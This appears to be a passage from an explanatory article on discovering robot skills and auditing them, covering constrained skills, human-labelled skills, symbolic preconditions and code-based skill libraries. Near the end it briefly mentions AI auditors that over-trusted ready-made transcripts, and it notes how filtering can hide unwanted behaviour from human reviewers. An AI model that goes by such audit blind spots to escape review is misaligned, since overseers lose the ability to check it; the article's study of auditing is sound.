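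In these tests, the restriction didn't reduce exploration. In a version of the four rooms with a tool in each room, focused skills covered 2.7 to 5.3 times as much as ordinary skills when the same number were run in sequence. DUSDi did about as well, so the gain comes from giving skills separate targets rather than from the penalty.

The agent's own position counts as a variable, so the agent learned to return to where it started after collecting an object. The extra movement is a drawback, but it could help a kitchen arm because the next skill would start from a familiar pose.

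Two of the three versions compare only the first and last states, so they wouldn't penalize a skill that turned a burner on and then off again before finishing. The method also needs a complete list of variables, which is easy to supply in a grid world. But the simulated kitchen doesn't track water, so a skill could empty the kettle without penalty.

### Constraints and human labels

Another approach is to leave the codes alone and restrict the behaviour. Kim, Kwon and colleagues' safety-aware skill discovery, from 2023, added constraints that a user defined in advance. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applies a similar idea to learning on a physical robot, where a fall can cause damage. Each skill *z* must satisfy:

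*C*(*s*, *z*) = E[Σ γⁱ*c*ₜ₊ᵢ] ≤ 0

Here *c* is the cost at each future step and γ discounts later steps. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the constraint allows no falls. But the robot uses a learned estimate of *C*, which can be wrong in states the robot has rarely visited. The constraint also covers only the dangers written into the cost.

People can instead judge behaviour as it appears. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), people compare pairs of behaviours, and the software learns a reward from their preferences. In tests that included a room with hazards to avoid, the skills matched human values in "most environments", but not all. The study also found that making one weight negative could produce skills contrary to human values, so an auditor should check that weight.

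The same researchers later replaced comparisons with labels. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask a person to put each short stretch of movement into a category, such as "running", or mark it "irrelevant". A network learns to predict the labels. Part of each skill code specifies a category, and the robot earns more when the network recognises that category in its behaviour:

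*r* = log(exp(*q*_c) / Σ exp(*q*_j))

The *q* values are the network's scores for the categories. Suppose they are 2 for "running", 0 for "jumping" and 0 for "irrelevant". A skill that should run then gets a reward of log(7.39/9.39), or about −0.24. If the scores for "running" and "irrelevant" are swapped, the reward is about −2.24.

Labels waste less of people's time than comparisons when there are many categories. Suppose half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest is spread evenly over 16 categories. A label then has a 50% chance of revealing something about a relevant category. Hussonnois and colleagues calculate that a comparison meant to teach one chosen category is informative only 3% of the time. They count just one order of the two clips, but counting both would raise the figure to only 6%.

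The main experiments used 1,400 labels from a program that imitated a person. With 40 labels, the method performed worse but still better than one without human feedback. In the one test with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, or one every three seconds. The task was simple, and each label needed only a glance at a drawn path. Labelling a robot's movements from video would take longer.

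The real labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside a target area, while the program rejected them. The resulting skills still looked similar.

Hussonnois and colleagues cite unsafe behaviour as a reason for their work, but they don't report how often the finished skills did anything unsafe. A skill that counts as relevant isn't necessarily safe, either. Their categories were benchmark tasks, and the skills they show include backflips, which could wreck a physical robot.

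Filtering movements to save labels creates another problem for an audit. Before asking for labels, the software discards any movement that the network already predicts is irrelevant. This raised the share of labels that went to relevant categories to more than half in every domain. For one simulated robot, the share was 2% when movements were chosen at random. But the network is likely to classify new and unwanted behaviour as irrelevant, so people may never see it. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen movements would help.

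### Symbols for conditions and effects

Labels describe a whole skill, but they don't specify when it can start or what it will change. Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SymSkill*, at the University of Pennsylvania, learn both from recordings without labels or marked boundaries:

1. Software cuts each recording where an object starts or stops moving. This separates the gripper's approach from the part in which it moves the object.
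2. A vision-language model looks at a few frames and picks the object that the moving one is heading for, such as a pan for a lid.
3. The software models the usual position and angle of one object relative to another, and turns this into a symbol. "Lid in cookware" is true when the lid is close enough to its usual place on the pan.
4. It compares the symbols before and after each segment. The ones that change become the skill's effects, and the ones that were true before every similar segment become its preconditions.
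5. It fits a movement policy to each group of segments.

The preconditions serve as an option's initiation set. A planner can then search for a sequence of skills whose combined effects achieve a goal. While the robot moves, the software checks that the expected symbols stay true and replans if they don't.

Shao and colleagues tested a robot on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, with five to ten demonstrations and ten trials per task. The robot succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 65% when it didn't check the symbols during execution. It moved an object from the counter to the stove in only 20% of trials, but turned the stove on in all ten trials and off in eight.

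Shao and colleagues made these tasks easier by keeping only one version of each fixture, such as cabinets that open to the left. The method also needs the exact position of every object, which they tracked with motion capture when using a physical Franka arm. The method learned 11 skills from about five minutes of a person handling a pan, a lid, plates and a banana. In one run, the robot put the banana on a plate even though people closed the lid, moved the plate and added an obstacle. They don't report a success rate for the physical robot.

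The rule for preconditions can turn coincidences into requirements. One skill picks up an object from a red plate only if something is on a white plate, because that was true in every demonstration. A person reading the list of preconditions can easily spot this mistake, which would be much harder with a neural network's start classifier.

### Skills as text and code

A skill can also be a written procedure. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, uses a language model to write robot programs, run them and study the failures. When a correction works, the system can save the idea behind it as a skill. The skill describes the problem, when the advice applies and what to do, and sometimes includes sample code.

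For example, a simulated robot could see a radio on a table but couldn't reach it. The log showed that it kept trying to stop too close to the table, and the planner rejected those positions as collision risks. The model rewrote the program to approach from other directions, and "try another angle" became a skill. A skill enters the library only after another copy of the model repeats its success.

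On a set of simulated tabletop tasks with changed layouts or goals, ASPIRE succeeded 72% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier code-writing system reached 18%, and the vision-language-action model π0.5 reached 13%. ASPIRE had first practised each task on 15 other layouts, which accounts for some of the gap. With Claude Opus 5.5, it averaged 99% over 80 tasks, including an additional set of long tasks.

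Lu and colleagues also gave three skills from simulation to a model programming a physical two-armed robot.

| Task | Success without the skill | Success with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a drinks can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

In a separate test, the robot learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. It failed in the first episode, which lasted 51 minutes, and succeeded in the next two, which took 39 and 77 minutes. The average time per turn of the cube fell from about 17 minutes to 3, but a person provided guidance at the start and reset the scene between episodes.

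The cost to discovery is that programs can use only the functions people have provided for seeing, planning and moving. A bigger library also doesn't help with every task. Lu and colleagues gave the model libraries built from different numbers of earlier tasks, then had it write one program for each new long task without practice. These are success rates over 50 layouts when the new task itself was altered:

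| New task | No library | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coffee pots on the stove | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Stove and one coffee pot | 0% | 2% | 68% | 26% |
| Soup and tomato sauce | 78% | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| Average of ten tasks | 9% | 22% | 29% | 38% |

Each figure comes from a single program, so some of the variation may be chance. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that saved skills can become outdated or misleading, and that the system checks each skill only when it enters the library. An auditor who approved the soup program written with no library couldn't assume that the next version would work.

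A skill file can also list the skill's limits. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes each robot skill in a file that lists when it applies, which tools it uses, what inputs it needs and how it can end. The software rejects skills outside the approved set. But the model can also write new stages, which are labeled only "generated", so an auditor has to read those separately.

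### Whether a readable skill is an auditable one

Readable descriptions can be incomplete. Shao and colleagues' symbols mostly describe where objects are relative to one another, so a skill's description cannot list "spills the water" as an effect. Their method also assumes that the gripper moves at most one object at a time. An arm that pushed a glass while lifting a lid would violate that assumption.

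The words can also be misleading. In the test on the physical arm, the red plate had the type "drawer" and the dish rack had the type "cabinet", so "Pick thing from drawer" meant taking something off a plate. The planner would work equally well with any names, but a person with only the list would picture the wrong action.

Code has a similar gap wherever it calls a neural network. An ASPIRE program can call a perception tool to find an object from a written description. A line that calls the tool to look for the kettle is easy to read, but it doesn't show what the tool will return when a metal jug is nearby. If a program makes five such calls, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 5% of runs will use at least one wrong result, even though the program's text is the same in every run.

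A readable layer can be useful even if it is incomplete, because it can show an auditor where to look. Lu and colleagues compared programs that different models wrote for pushing a plate to a stove when a bowl and a box were in the way. Claude Opus 5.5's program pushed the bowl and the box aside first and succeeded 84% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra's lifted the plate over them and succeeded 62% of the time. Judged by success rate alone, the first program is better, but it would be the worse choice if the bowl were a full glass. Someone reading the code could find the extra pushes before running anything.

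Code also lets an auditor test the unreadable parts separately. The auditor can run the perception tool on hundreds of pictures of kettles and jugs without moving the arm. When a program changes, the auditor can compare the two versions line by line, which can't usefully be done with a neural network's weights.

An auditor can use symbols to search for dangerous sequences of skills. Instead of running 160,000 combinations, the auditor could give the planner an unsafe goal, such as a towel on the stove with the knob turned on. If the planner finds a sequence, the auditor can run it in simulation. If it finds none, the danger may still exist, because a mistaken precondition, like the one about the white plate, can rule out a sequence that the robot's policies could carry out.

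This evidence doesn't show how many more problems people find when skills are readable. Cathomen and colleagues call their skills interpretable because an operator can command each factor, but they didn't test whether other people could predict the results. Readable descriptions could even make an audit worse if auditors trust them too much. The AI auditors in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests made this mistake with ready-made transcripts. Auditors of robot skills should therefore choose some starting states and skill codes at random, and have someone who hasn't read the descriptions examine those runs.
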